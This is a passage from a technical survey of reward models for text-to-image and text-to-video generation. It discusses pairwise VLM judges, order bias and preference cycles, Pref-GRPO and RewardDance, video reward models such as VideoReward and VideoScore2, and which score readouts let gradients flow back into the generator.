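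Swap-Pair is Chang and colleagues' name for the method that adds log-odds. It can help most on close pairs. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared the three images that people ranked highest for each HPD v2 prompt, its two verdicts disagreed on 45% of pairs, all of which would be ties under vote counting.

Adding more images to the input can change how a VLM compares A with B. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B picked A from a set of three images, then switched to B when given a fourth that was made for a different prompt and that the model itself rated 1.1 out of 10. Trying up to fifty such inferior images changed the winner in a larger share of sets than trying fifty near-identical copies of one of them, by 22 to 31 percentage points across the five models. With Swap-Pair, which never shows the model more than two images, the difference was at most 1.4 points.

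### Preference cycles

Removing order bias doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. A model can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that Bradley–Terry scores can't represent. Singh and Davidov (2024) point out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that standard comparison models share this limit because they assume a single merit value for each item.

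Cycles need not be mistakes. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, explains that they can arise when items have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. Take three images of a street musician, ranked from best to worst:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | A | B | C |
| Anatomy | B | C | A |
| Lighting | C | A | B |

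A judge that prefers whichever image is better on two of three criteria can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each verdict is reasonable, but no image is best because each one loses to another.

Chang and colleagues report cycles in 4.3% of the 256 groups of eight images. In the same share of groups, no image beat all seven others, so the figure probably counts only cycles that affect first place. For judges of text, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles generally became more common as the compared models got closer in quality, and that a weaker judge produced more of them. Images that one generator makes for one prompt are often close in quality, which makes them a difficult case.

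When verdicts form a cycle, adding an image can also change the winner by win count, even if the earlier verdicts stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win, and a tie-break picks A. Now add image D, which beats A but loses to B and C. B and C have two wins each and A still has one, so A can no longer come first. When Swap-Pair has to pick one image, it first drops any image X if some rival beats both X and every image X beats. Here it drops D, because C beats both D and A, the only image D beats. That leaves the original three-way tie, so A still wins.

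### Win rates within a group: Pref-GRPO

Policy-gradient training needs a number for every image, not a list of verdicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, get one from a small tournament. The generator makes G images for one prompt, a pairwise model compares them, and each image's reward is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

The win rates then replace the scores in Flow-GRPO's advantage formula. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) uses the same reward.

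Win rates are meant to fix a problem caused by that formula's division by the group standard deviation. Pointwise models often give nearly equal scores to similar images from one prompt, which makes the standard deviation small. Dividing by it turns small, meaningless differences into large advantages, and the generator learns from them. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

Here is an example with four images. In the comparisons, B beats all the others, A beats C and D, and C beats D.

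| Image | Pointwise score | Advantage from scores | Wins | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.52 | +1.63 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| B | 3.50 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| C | 3.49 | −0.82 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 3.49 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The problem is that scores of 4.5, 3.5, 3.0 and 3.0 would give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, even though the gaps between these new scores are fifty times larger.

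However, win rates are also divided by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images without ties or cycles, their advantages are always +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the images are almost indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues derive a training gradient that grows as the standard deviation shrinks, but the gaps between the scores shrink with it. The average squared advantage is always 1 for both scores and win rates, so the wider spread of win rates can't be why they help.

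A better argument for win rates is that they may be more reliable. When scores are nearly equal, more of each gap is likely to be error, and the division gives that error full weight. Win rates reduce this problem if comparing two outputs directly produces fewer errors than subtracting their separate scores. They also keep one extreme score from dominating the group.

However, a win rate doesn't record how much better one image is than another, and it hides cycles. If D beat B in the example, A and B would have two wins each, and C and D one each. The advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, so B would get the same reward as A despite losing to one of the weakest images. The average win rate is also 0.5 in every group without ties, so it can't show whether the generator is improving during training.

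To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt and UnifiedReward-Think as the pairwise judge. They evaluated the trained model on GenEval and on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks images for 600 prompts against specific requirements.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
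| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward score, converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The fourth row is the important control because it keeps UnifiedReward's pointwise scores but uses them only to decide which image wins each pair. This conversion accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gains over the UnifiedReward score on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 came with a change of judge, from UnifiedReward to a model that compares images directly, reasons in writing and was trained differently. Wang and colleagues describe the relative objective as the key stabilising factor, pointing to sample images in which an unnatural darkening largely goes away after the conversion, but most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge.

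They also flipped 10% of the verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random errors partly cancel over many comparisons, but order bias doesn't, because it always shifts verdicts in the same direction. Pref-GRPO's released code compares each pair only once. When Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B this way, the first-shown image won 62.5% of comparisons. The average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's place in the group has nothing to do with its quality.

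In their retest, Pref-GRPO's released reward gave a much smaller benefit. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and counted how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. The average over eight training runs was 58.5% for Pref-GRPO and 57.4% for UnifiedReward's pointwise score. The standard deviation across runs was between five and six points, so the 1.1-point gap is no evidence of a difference. The generator, training length and benchmark all differed from the original test, which may explain the smaller benefit.

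The same experiments include a cleaner test of pairing, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge throughout and 16 training runs per method:

| How Qwen3-VL-8B judged the images | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| Grades, one image at a time | 56.2% |
| Comparisons in one order | 62.6% |
| Comparisons in both orders, counting votes | 63.2% |
| Comparisons in both orders, adding log-odds (Swap-Pair) | 66.4% |

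Training used each grade's rank within its group, so every row uses a relative reward. Pairing alone adds 6.4 points, about three times the standard error. Swap-Pair's lead over vote counting is less certain. With eight more runs of each, it was 2.6 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Human raters also preferred the Swap-Pair model's images to the original generator's in 62.0% of 1,500 judgements.

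### Beating a reference image: RewardDance

A verdict can also become a reward if every new image faces the same opponent. In RewardDance, from ByteDance, the VLM receives two images x₁ and x₂, their prompt y, and an instruction i. The instruction lists what to consider, such as the objects, any text in the image, the style and the setting, and asks whether image 2 is better than image 1. The reward is the probability that the next token is "yes":

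r = P("yes" | x₁, x₂, y, i)

Given a reference as image 1 and a new output as image 2, the pairwise model estimates the probability that the new output wins, and this probability is the reward. The reward doesn't depend on the other images in a training batch, and it can rise as the generator improves. If the reference is always in the same position, a constant order bias adds the same amount to every new output's log-odds and doesn't change their ranking. The probability changes smoothly with the image, unlike a count of wins, so Wu and colleagues can train the generator by reward backpropagation.

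They choose references by best-of-N selection. Before reward training starts, the generator makes N images for each prompt. RewardDance compares them in pairs, and the images with the most wins become the references. Wu and colleagues tested several choices with Seedream-3.0, ByteDance's image generator. Human evaluators checked whether its images for 240 prompts showed the key elements of each prompt, on a scale up to 100:

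| Reference images | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Best 2 of 16 | 83.6 |
| Best 2 of 6 | 83.1 |
| Both of 2, with no selection | 82.7 |
| Worst 2 of 16 | 80.6 |

Choosing the best of 16 as the reference gains 0.9 points over no selection, while choosing the worst loses 2.1. A strong reference may help because it keeps the comparison where the sigmoid is steep, so differences between candidates change the reward more. Suppose one candidate leads another by 1 on a Bradley–Terry scale. If the reference is as good as the weaker candidate, their chances of beating it are 50% and 73%, a difference of 23 percentage points. If the reference is 4 lower on that scale than the weaker candidate, the chances are 98.2% and 99.3%, and the reward hardly distinguishes them.

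Wu and colleagues also trained RewardDance on written reasoning from a stronger VLM, SEED-VL 1.5. Some examples give the reasoning before the answer and others after it. When scoring outputs, the model answers first, so it only has to generate one token to produce the reward. Training on this reasoning raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6.

The main experiment varies the size of the reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, using VLMs from the InternVL family. These are the alignment scores:

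| Generator and use of the reward | No reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream-3.0, training | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, training | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream-3.0, search without training | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

For Seedream, the largest reward model adds 10.7 points and the smallest adds 0.8. FLUX.1-dev gets more than half of its total gain from the 1B reward model, and only 0.6 points from increasing the reward model's size from 8B to 26B. The same increase adds 3.2 points for the full version of Seedream and 1.8 for a smaller version. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators benefit more from larger reward models, though the evidence comes from very few generators.

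In the last row, the reward model guides a search instead of training the generator. The generator starts from several noise samples, and the search repeatedly keeps those that the reward model scores highest. This search uses RewardDance's pointwise variant, and its results still improve with every increase in the reward model's size, so the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on comparing outputs in pairs.

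### How much of the gain comes from pairing?

Wu and colleagues also compared three designs at the same size, 8B:

| Reward model | Seedream-3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| Pointwise, with a head | 80.7 | 70.8 |
| Pointwise, with "yes" probability | 81.0 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise, with "yes" probability | 81.6 | 73.0 |

On Seedream, an ordinary pointwise model with a head provides 6.6 points of the 7.5-point gain, the change of readout adds 0.3 and pairing adds 0.6. On FLUX.1-dev, the head-based model provides 3.8 of 6.0 points, the readout adds 0.8 and pairing adds 1.4. Pairing also changes the training loss. The pointwise "yes" model learns mainly through a Bradley–Terry loss, while the pairwise model learns to predict "yes" or "no" directly, so some of the gain attributed to pairing could come from the loss.

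Wu and colleagues report no error bars. If each of the 240 prompts were scored pass or fail, a score of 81 would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Partial credit and the use of the same prompts for every model make the real uncertainty smaller, but the differences of 0.3 and 0.6 could still easily be noise. Results also vary between training runs. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, Swap-Pair's lead over judging all eight images at once was 1.1 points in the first three runs of each method and 11.4 points over sixteen. RewardDance's two small differences point the same way on two generators, but this is only mild support for them.

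The evidence for a benefit from size is stronger, since Seedream's scores rise at every step in both training and search. The evidence for reasoning data comes next. Adding it raises the 8B model's score by 2.0 points, which closes more than half the gap to the 26B model, though this too is a single comparison. The evidence for a benefit from the "yes" readout is weakest.

Pairing made a larger difference for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had not been trained as a reward model. Its separate grades were too coarse to distinguish similar images, and comparing the images directly avoided this problem. RewardDance's pointwise baselines had already learned from preference pairs to score similar images differently, so direct comparison added less. Pairing probably helps a developer with an off-the-shelf VLM more than one who can train a good pointwise model.

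## What changes when the output is a video?

A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 images, and each can look good while the clip as a whole looks wrong. For example, a cup may change colour halfway through, a walker's feet may slide over the ground, or a ball may stop in mid-air. A video reward model has to judge changes between frames as well as everything an image reward model judges.

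Researchers divide video quality into different dimensions. Liu, Liu and colleagues' VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. Motion quality covers stability from frame to frame, natural and physically plausible movement, and whether anything moves at all. Text alignment includes actions and camera movements. The earlier *VideoScore* (2024) has five dimensions, including temporal consistency and the amount of movement. In its successor, *VideoScore2* (2025), He, Jiang and colleagues reduced these to visual quality, text alignment, and physical or common-sense consistency. They dropped the amount of movement because it depends mostly on the prompt.

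### Why not average an image score over the frames?

The simplest video scorer applies an image reward model r to n frames x₁, …, xₙ and averages the results:

R = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ, c)

The average of the per-frame scores doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A clip of a woman pouring tea into a cup gets the same score when it is played backwards, with the tea rising into the pot. Because an average can't exceed its largest term, freezing the clip on its highest-scoring frame never lowers the score and usually raises it. Also, no single frame can show that someone sat down and then stood up again.

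Even so, image scorers predict human choices between videos fairly well. Xu, Huang and colleagues compared several of them with video models on GenAI-Bench, which contains short clips from mostly older generators, and on the video part of their own MonetBench. The table gives accuracy on pairs where people had a preference:

| Reward model | Designed for | GenAI-Bench | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|---|
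| PickScore | Images | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | Images | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| VideoScore | Videos | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| VisionReward | Videos | 74.4% | 72.1% |

PickScore, an image model, beats both video models on GenAI-Bench, probably because the clip with better frames often has better motion too. VisionReward's ten-point lead on MonetBench is the best evidence here that a video model can improve on an image model, although its training clips came from the same three generators as the test clips.

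A reward model can process a whole clip without using the order of its frames. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling the segments of a clip. The best reward model preferred the original only 60.8% of the time, while people always did. A scorer that focuses on individual frames can still be useful for a narrower job. REACT, from *Thinking with Frames* (2026), checks frames for structural distortions, and its overall preference accuracy is only slightly below that of video-based evaluators.

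### How many frames, and how large?

Processing every pixel of a clip would take a VLM too much compute, so the reward model uses a sample of frames. One option is to fix the number of frames. With eight, a two-second clip gets one every quarter of a second and a six-second clip gets one every three quarters of a second. A car driving at the same speed in both moves three times as far between frames in the longer clip. Unless the input also records the time between frames, the model can't distinguish a faster car from a longer gap between frames.

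Sampling at a fixed rate keeps the interval between frames the same whatever the clip's length. At two frames per second, a two-second clip supplies four frames and a six-second clip supplies twelve, all half a second apart. Liu and colleagues found that a constant interval made judgements of motion noticeably better, especially when clips differed in length. VideoReward therefore samples at two frames per second and shrinks each frame to roughly the area of a 448 by 448 pixel square, keeping its proportions. VideoScore2 also uses two frames per second by default.

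The number of tokens follows from these choices. Qwen2-VL, the VLM behind VideoReward, combines two consecutive sampled frames and makes one token from each square of 28 by 28 pixels. A 448 by 448 frame has 16 × 16 = 256 such squares. Ten frames form five pairs, so a five-second clip takes up

5 × 256 = 1,280 tokens

which is five times as many as one image of that size. The same calculation shows what finer sampling would require:

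| Frame size | 2 frames per second (10 frames) | 24 frames per second (120 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 448 × 448 | 1,280 tokens | 15,360 tokens |
| 1280 × 720 | about 6,000 tokens | about 72,000 tokens |

For a 1280 by 720 clip at 24 frames per second, VideoReward's settings keep one frame in twelve and about a fifth of the pixels in each, or roughly 2% of all pixels. A glitch that lasts two frames has a one-in-six chance of appearing in the sample. Liu and colleagues report that higher resolution and more frames generally improved their reward model, so the settings are a compromise between performance and computation.

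Models with a fixed limit on frames have to skip more of a longer clip, which makes the problem worse. *VR-Thinker* (2025) presents a reasoning model that has no preset limit and uses the frames themselves as it reasons. The model was trained only on video preferences, yet it was more accurate than UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think, which were also trained on images.

### VideoReward: three labels for every pair

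To train VideoReward, Liu and colleagues collected material for prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. GPT-4o expanded this material and the team filtered it, leaving 16,000 prompts. Twelve generators turned these into 108,000 videos lasting three to six seconds. The generators date from June 2023 (Gen-2) to September 2024 (Kling 1.5).

The team formed 182,000 pairs of videos, with each pair made by two different generators from the same prompt. Clips from the six newest generators fill about four fifths of the places in these pairs. Three annotators judged every pair and recorded a win, a loss or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. If they disagreed, another reviewer decided. Separate labels can show that a clip won on visual quality but lost on motion quality, which a single overall label would hide.

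The backbone is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss with ties and updates the whole vision encoder but only LoRA matrices in the language model. The model outputs three scores, which the team puts on a common scale using a set of validation videos and then averages into an overall score.

Separate scores let a developer choose what to improve, and they expose the trade-offs. Liu and colleagues steered a generator during sampling with a related reward model that works on noisy latents, and varied the weight of each dimension. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the steered videos above the original generator's:

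| Weights (visual : motion : text) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

When text alignment gets no weight, the videos look and move better by VideoReward's own measure but match their prompts much less often. A developer who tracked only the average of the three scores could miss that decline.

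### Keeping the prompt out of the visual score

A sharp, well-lit clip of a dog has the same visual quality whether the prompt asked for a dog or a cat. But many scalar models compute all their scores from the final hidden state, which also reflects the prompt, so the visual score can fall just because the clip shows the wrong animal. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage.

Since each position in the VLM takes in information only from earlier ones, they put VideoReward's input in this order:

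1. the video
2. instructions for judging visual quality, followed by a special visual-quality token
3. instructions for judging motion quality, followed by a motion-quality token
4. instructions for judging text alignment, then the prompt, followed by a text-alignment token

The prompt comes after the visual-quality and motion-quality tokens, so their hidden states can't contain information from it. The text-alignment token comes last, so its hidden state can contain information from both the video and the prompt. One linear layer converts the three hidden states into scores.

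Replacing a shared final token with these three tokens changed accuracy only slightly on VideoGen-RewardBench, the team's own benchmark. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 73.6% overall and from 72.4% to 74.7% on motion quality, but fell from 76.3% to 75.7% on visual quality. This test can't show the full benefit, because both clips in a pair have the same prompt and any leakage that affects them equally cancels out. The separation matters more when a developer compares visual scores across prompts, for example to filter a dataset.

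The instructions tell the model to give a largely static clip a low motion score, and that score can't depend on the prompt. The drawback is that a calm shot of a still lake loses points even if the user asked for one.

### Why VideoScore failed on newer videos

VideoGen-RewardBench contains 26,500 pairs of videos that 12 generators made from 420 prompts. The clips last four to six seconds and have resolutions of up to 576 by 1024. Most clips in GenAI-Bench last only 2 to 2.5 seconds, at around 320 by 512. Liu and colleagues tested several reward models on both benchmarks, leaving out pairs that people had called ties:

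| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, overall | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

The last three columns also refer to VideoGen-RewardBench. VideoScore is nearly as accurate as VideoReward on the older clips but no better than guessing on the newer ones. Its 37,600 training videos came from early generators and lasted only one to three seconds. As with the older image datasets, flaws that used to be decisive are now rarer. Careless labels are an unlikely cause of the poor results on newer clips, because twenty expert raters graded the training videos.

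The most plausible explanation for VideoScore's failure is the age of its training videos. Its training by regression on grades explains the failure less well, because a version of VideoReward trained the same way still reached 70.2%. Size is not the reason, since VideoScore has about 8 billion parameters and VideoReward about 2 billion. LiFT, a VLM judge with 40 billion, also did worse than VideoReward on both benchmarks. The labels in VideoGen-RewardBench could favour VideoReward because the same team wrote the annotation guidelines for both, but VisionReward, from another team, still reached 67.6%.

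VideoReward has the opposite weakness. Liu and colleagues calculated its GenAI-Bench figure from the text-alignment score alone, because they considered the look and motion of the old clips too different from its training data. When Li and colleagues tested nine models on GenAI-Bench, VideoReward came seventh, perhaps because they used all three of its scores. The clips in VideoGen-RewardBench are also dated. They are from 2024, so a high score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on videos from 2026 generators.

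### VideoScore2: written reasons for each grade

He and colleagues rebuilt VideoScore with newer videos and written reasoning. Their dataset has 27,168 clips from more than 20 generators, from the early ModelScope to Kling 1.6. Annotators graded each clip from 1 to 5 on the three dimensions and added short comments, for example that a requested action was missing.

Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded the comments into full explanations and proposed grades without knowing the human ones. In a check of 14,853 grades, it matched the annotator exactly on 32% and was one point off on another 52%. The team kept the human grade when the two differed by at most one point, averaged them when they differed by two, and had Claude try again when they differed by more. GPT-5-mini then edited explanations to fit the final grades, for example changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". Some of the training text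 therefore describes what would justify a grade rather than what someone saw in the clip. *FIRM-Video* (2026) criticises these explanations as hard to verify and builds its own training data from checklists.

VideoScore2 starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was first trained to imitate explanations and grades, then trained with GRPO, where it received the full reward only if all three of its grades matched the human ones. On 500 held-out videos, its grades matched the human grades exactly in 44.4% of cases and were within one point in 90.8%.

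VideoScore2 is less good at choosing between videos. On VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties included, He and colleagues measured 51.5% for VideoScore2 and 59.7% for VideoReward. Two image-quality models, Q-Insight and DeQA-Score, reached about 54%. Before the GRPO stage, a version of VideoScore2 trained with explanations scored 50.8% on this test, compared with 54.7% for a version trained without them, although the explanations improved accuracy on grading tasks.

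Part of the problem may be the formula that converts grades into finer scores. VideoScore2 multiplies the most likely grade by its probability:

score = s\* × q(s\*), where s\* is the most likely grade

A clip with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 scores 2.4 (0.6 × 4). A clip with a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 2 scores 2.7 (0.9 × 3), so the worse clip ranks higher. The expected grade, which Z-Reward uses, would be 4.4 for the first clip and 2.9 for the second.

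Accuracy figures that include ties also depend on how large a score difference must be to count as a preference. *VideoGen-RewardBench* tries every possible threshold for each model and reports the best result. He et al. instead count any difference below 5% of a model's score range as a tie. VideoScore gets 41.8% with its best threshold, while its updated version gets 16.8% with the 5% threshold.

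### Newer reasoning judges

When a model writes its reasoning and then a grade, GRPO gives the whole text one reward. If the grade is wrong, the reward doesn't show whether the reasoning or the final step failed. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the reasoning from the scoring. Its model, DeScore, writes its reasoning about one video, and then a special token and a small head turn everything so far into a number. GRPO trains the reasoning, and a Bradley–Terry loss trains the score. In the first stage of training, the team randomly removes the reasoning from some examples so the head also learns to use the video itself.

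In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model is first given only the prompt and the quality dimension, and writes a rubric of several criteria with weights and scoring tips. Once it has the video, it computes an expected grade for each criterion and takes the weighted sum. The rubric counters a tendency to give nearly everything a high grade. When an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its grades directly, they averaged 4.7, compared with 3.7 from people, and it gave both videos the same grade in 182 of 240 pairs.

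This table compares the newer models with VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties:

| Reward model | Visual quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | – | 58.2% |
| VideoScore2 | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| RewardVerse | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| DeScore | – | 76.8% |

DeScore's 76.8% accuracy covers text alignment only, so it should be compared with VideoReward's 72.2% on text alignment rather than its overall 73.6%. DeScore was trained on only 22,000 pairs, but its backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also larger and newer than VideoReward's. With the same backbone and data, adding reasoning raised accuracy from 58.9% to 65.4% in the first stage of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DeScore may be weaker at spotting implausible motion and visual artefacts, because its labels concern how well the video matches the prompt.

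RewardVerse trails VideoReward, as expected for a model that learned from only 480 pairs. Tang and colleagues also used each model to train the generator Wan-2.2 for visual quality. Training with VideoReward lowered the generator's text score on VBench, an automated benchmark, from 0.428 to 0.392, while training with RewardVerse raised it to 0.446. VideoReward's visual score is computed without the prompt, so it doesn't penalise a good-looking clip of the wrong thing. If the training used only that score, this would explain the drop.

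As of October 2026, two models from the UnifiedReward family led VideoGen-RewardBench in Li and colleagues' comparison of nine models, with VideoReward third. The comparison did not include DeScore or RewardVerse. One of the two leaders belongs to the UnifiedReward-Flex line, introduced in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. UnifiedReward-Flex compares two videos on three standard dimensions and adds others to suit the prompt, such as one for action and physics when a clip is full of movement and physical contact.

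### Physics, events and sound

Physical plausibility remains difficult to judge. VideoScore2 matched the human grade for visual quality exactly on 50.1% of its test videos, compared with 41.5% for the updated VideoScore. For physical consistency, the figures were nearly equal, at 39.1% and 38.9%. He and colleagues suggest that a video evaluator may need a model of how the world works.

Newer datasets measure more than smooth motion. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests whether generators can show how a situation would develop. It includes about 6,000 preference pairs for testing reward models, based on expert grades for reasoning, temporal consistency and aesthetics. A clip with smooth motion can therefore lose a comparison because it shows the wrong outcome.

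Some generators also produce sound, which adds errors that are noticeable only when the picture and audio are played together, such as a slam heard half a second before the door closes. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a pairwise model that receives both clips with their audio and grades each on five dimensions, including whether the picture and sound match.

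## Which designs let gradients flow back into the generator?

A score measures how good an image is, and its derivative shows how to change the image to raise that score. For a 1024 by 1024 image, the derivative contains more than three million numbers, one for each colour value. Reward backpropagation passes the derivative back through the generator and uses it to adjust the weights. This works only if every operation between the weights and the score is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the input causes a small, calculable change in the output.

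### From the score back to the weights

Write z_N for the initial noise, z₀ for the finished latent, and z_k for the latent with k denoising steps to go. A flow-matching generator with weights θ then produces a score in four stages:

1. The sampler takes N steps, z_{k−1} = z_k − Δt · v_θ(z_k, t_k, c), where v_θ is the predicted velocity.
2. The VAE decoder D turns the finished latent into an image, x = D(z₀).
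3. A preparation step S resizes the image for the reward model, x′ = S(x).
4. The reward model computes r(x′, c).

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these stages, starting from the score:

dr/dθ = ∂r/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂x · ∂x/∂z₀ · Σ_k (∂z₀/∂z_{k−1}) · (∂z_{k−1}/∂θ)

The sum runs over the denoising steps because every step uses the same weights. The last factor in each term is the direct effect of the weights on the output of step k, with z_k held fixed. The factor before it, ∂z₀/∂z_{k−1}, describes how a change in that output affects the finished latent, and it is a product of one matrix for each remaining step.

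If any factor is zero or undefined, the generator learns nothing through it, so each part of the chain needs checking:

- **The reward model.** Freezing its weights doesn't block the gradient. A frozen network still has a derivative with respect to its input, which is all the chain needs.
- **Resizing.** Bilinear and bicubic resizing make each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so they pass gradients. Ordinary image libraries often break the chain, because they round colours to whole numbers and run outside the software that tracks derivatives. The developer then has to rewrite the step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this for JPEG compression and trained a generator to make images that compress easily.
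- **Tokenizers.** A text tokenizer turns the prompt into whole numbers, which has no derivative. This is harmless because the prompt doesn't depend on the generator's weights, and it means that the generator and the reward model don't need to share a text tokenizer. An image tokenizer that replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed list does block the gradient, even if both models share it. Most VLMs avoid this by converting patches into continuous vectors.
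- **The decoder.** A VAE decoder is an ordinary neural network, so the only difficulty is the memory it takes up.
- **The sampler.** Random noise during sampling is no obstacle if the sampler draws it separately and adds it, since the output then still varies smoothly with the weights. Clark and colleagues found that a sampler with added noise worked about as well as a deterministic one.

### Which readouts pass the gradient?

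Embedding similarities and heads are the simplest cases, because the calculation that produces the score is smooth, and so are the networks before it.

The probability of "yes" also passes gradients. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, then P = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), and

∂P/∂x = P(1 − P) · ∂(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no)/∂x

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.01 or 0.99. An image that clearly fails therefore gives the generator almost no gradient. Using log P as the reward changes the factor to 1 − P, which is 0.99 when P is 0.01 and 0.01 when P is 0.99.

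For an expected grade μ = Σ s · q(s), the derivative with respect to the logit of grade s is q(s)(s − μ). The earlier image has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for grades 3, 4 and 5, so its expected grade is 4.2 and the three derivatives are −0.12, −0.12 and +0.24. The gradient changes the image so that a 5 becomes more likely and both lower grades become less likely, even though a 4 is the most likely grade.

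If a generator is trained on a pairwise probability and made both images, it can raise the probability that image 2 wins by making image 1 worse. Holding image 1 fixed prevents this, as RewardDance does with its reference images. A win rate has no useful gradient because it is based on a count of wins, which a small change to an image usually doesn't alter.

Sampled text has the same problem. Suppose a VLM writes "4" and a program converts it to a number. Brightening one pixel changes the token probabilities slightly, but the written grade either stays at 4 or jumps to another value, so the derivative of the parsed number is zero almost everywhere. The developer can often recover a gradient from the same VLM by computing the score from the token probabilities instead of the text.

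### When the model reasons first

Some models write their reasoning and then assign probabilities to the grades. The probabilities are differentiable, but they depend on text that the model sampled after seeing the image. Write ρ for the reasoning and μ(x, ρ) for the expected grade that follows it. The average score over all possible reasoning is

S(x) = Σ_ρ P(ρ | x) · μ(x, ρ)

and its derivative has two terms:

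∂S/∂x = Σ_ρ P(ρ | x) · ∂μ(x, ρ)/∂x + Σ_ρ μ(x, ρ) · ∂P(ρ | x)/∂x

Ordinary backpropagation through a generative reward model holds the sampled text fixed, so its gradient estimate omits the image's effect on what the reward model writes.

That omission can matter a great deal. Suppose a VLM writes either "the hand has six fingers" and a score of 2, or "the hand looks normal" and a score of 4. If it writes the first with probability p, the average score is 4 − 2p, so repairing the hand raises the average by lowering p. But if the score depends only on the text, the gradient with the text held fixed is zero. In practice the score can also depend directly on the image, so some gradient remains, though it may not reflect the fault that the text describes.

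A developer could estimate the missing gradient term by sampling several pieces of reasoning and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score. This estimate is noisy and requires many more backward passes. Z-Reward avoids the problem by training a student model to predict the teacher's grade probabilities without reasoning. The student's gradient is complete, but training matched only its scores to the teacher's, not the derivatives of those scores.

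| Readout | Examples | Does a gradient reach the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | PickScore, HPSv2 | Yes |
| Head, one output | ImageReward, HPSv3, VideoReward | Yes |
| Head, two outputs | DyCoRM | Yes, with the other image held fixed |
| "Yes" probability, one output | VQAScore, AutoRubric-T2I | Yes |
| "Yes" probability, two outputs | RewardDance | Yes, with the reference held fixed |
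| Expected grade without reasoning | Z-Reward's student | Yes |
| Expected grade after sampled reasoning | Z-Reward's teacher | Only partly |
| Sum of hard yes/no answers | VisionReward | No, unless probabilities replace the answers |
| Written grade or verdict | UnifiedReward, UnifiedReward-Think | No |
| Win rate | Pref-GRPO | No |

Jin and colleagues include a column for gradient support in their comparison of reward models. They tick PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, VideoReward and RewardDance, which agrees with the table above. They also tick VisionReward, but its published formula adds up answers of 0 or 1, so the tick is right only if someone replaces those answers with probabilities. They tick GenRM-CoT too, although they list it as a model that reasons before scoring, so an ordinary gradient would be incomplete.

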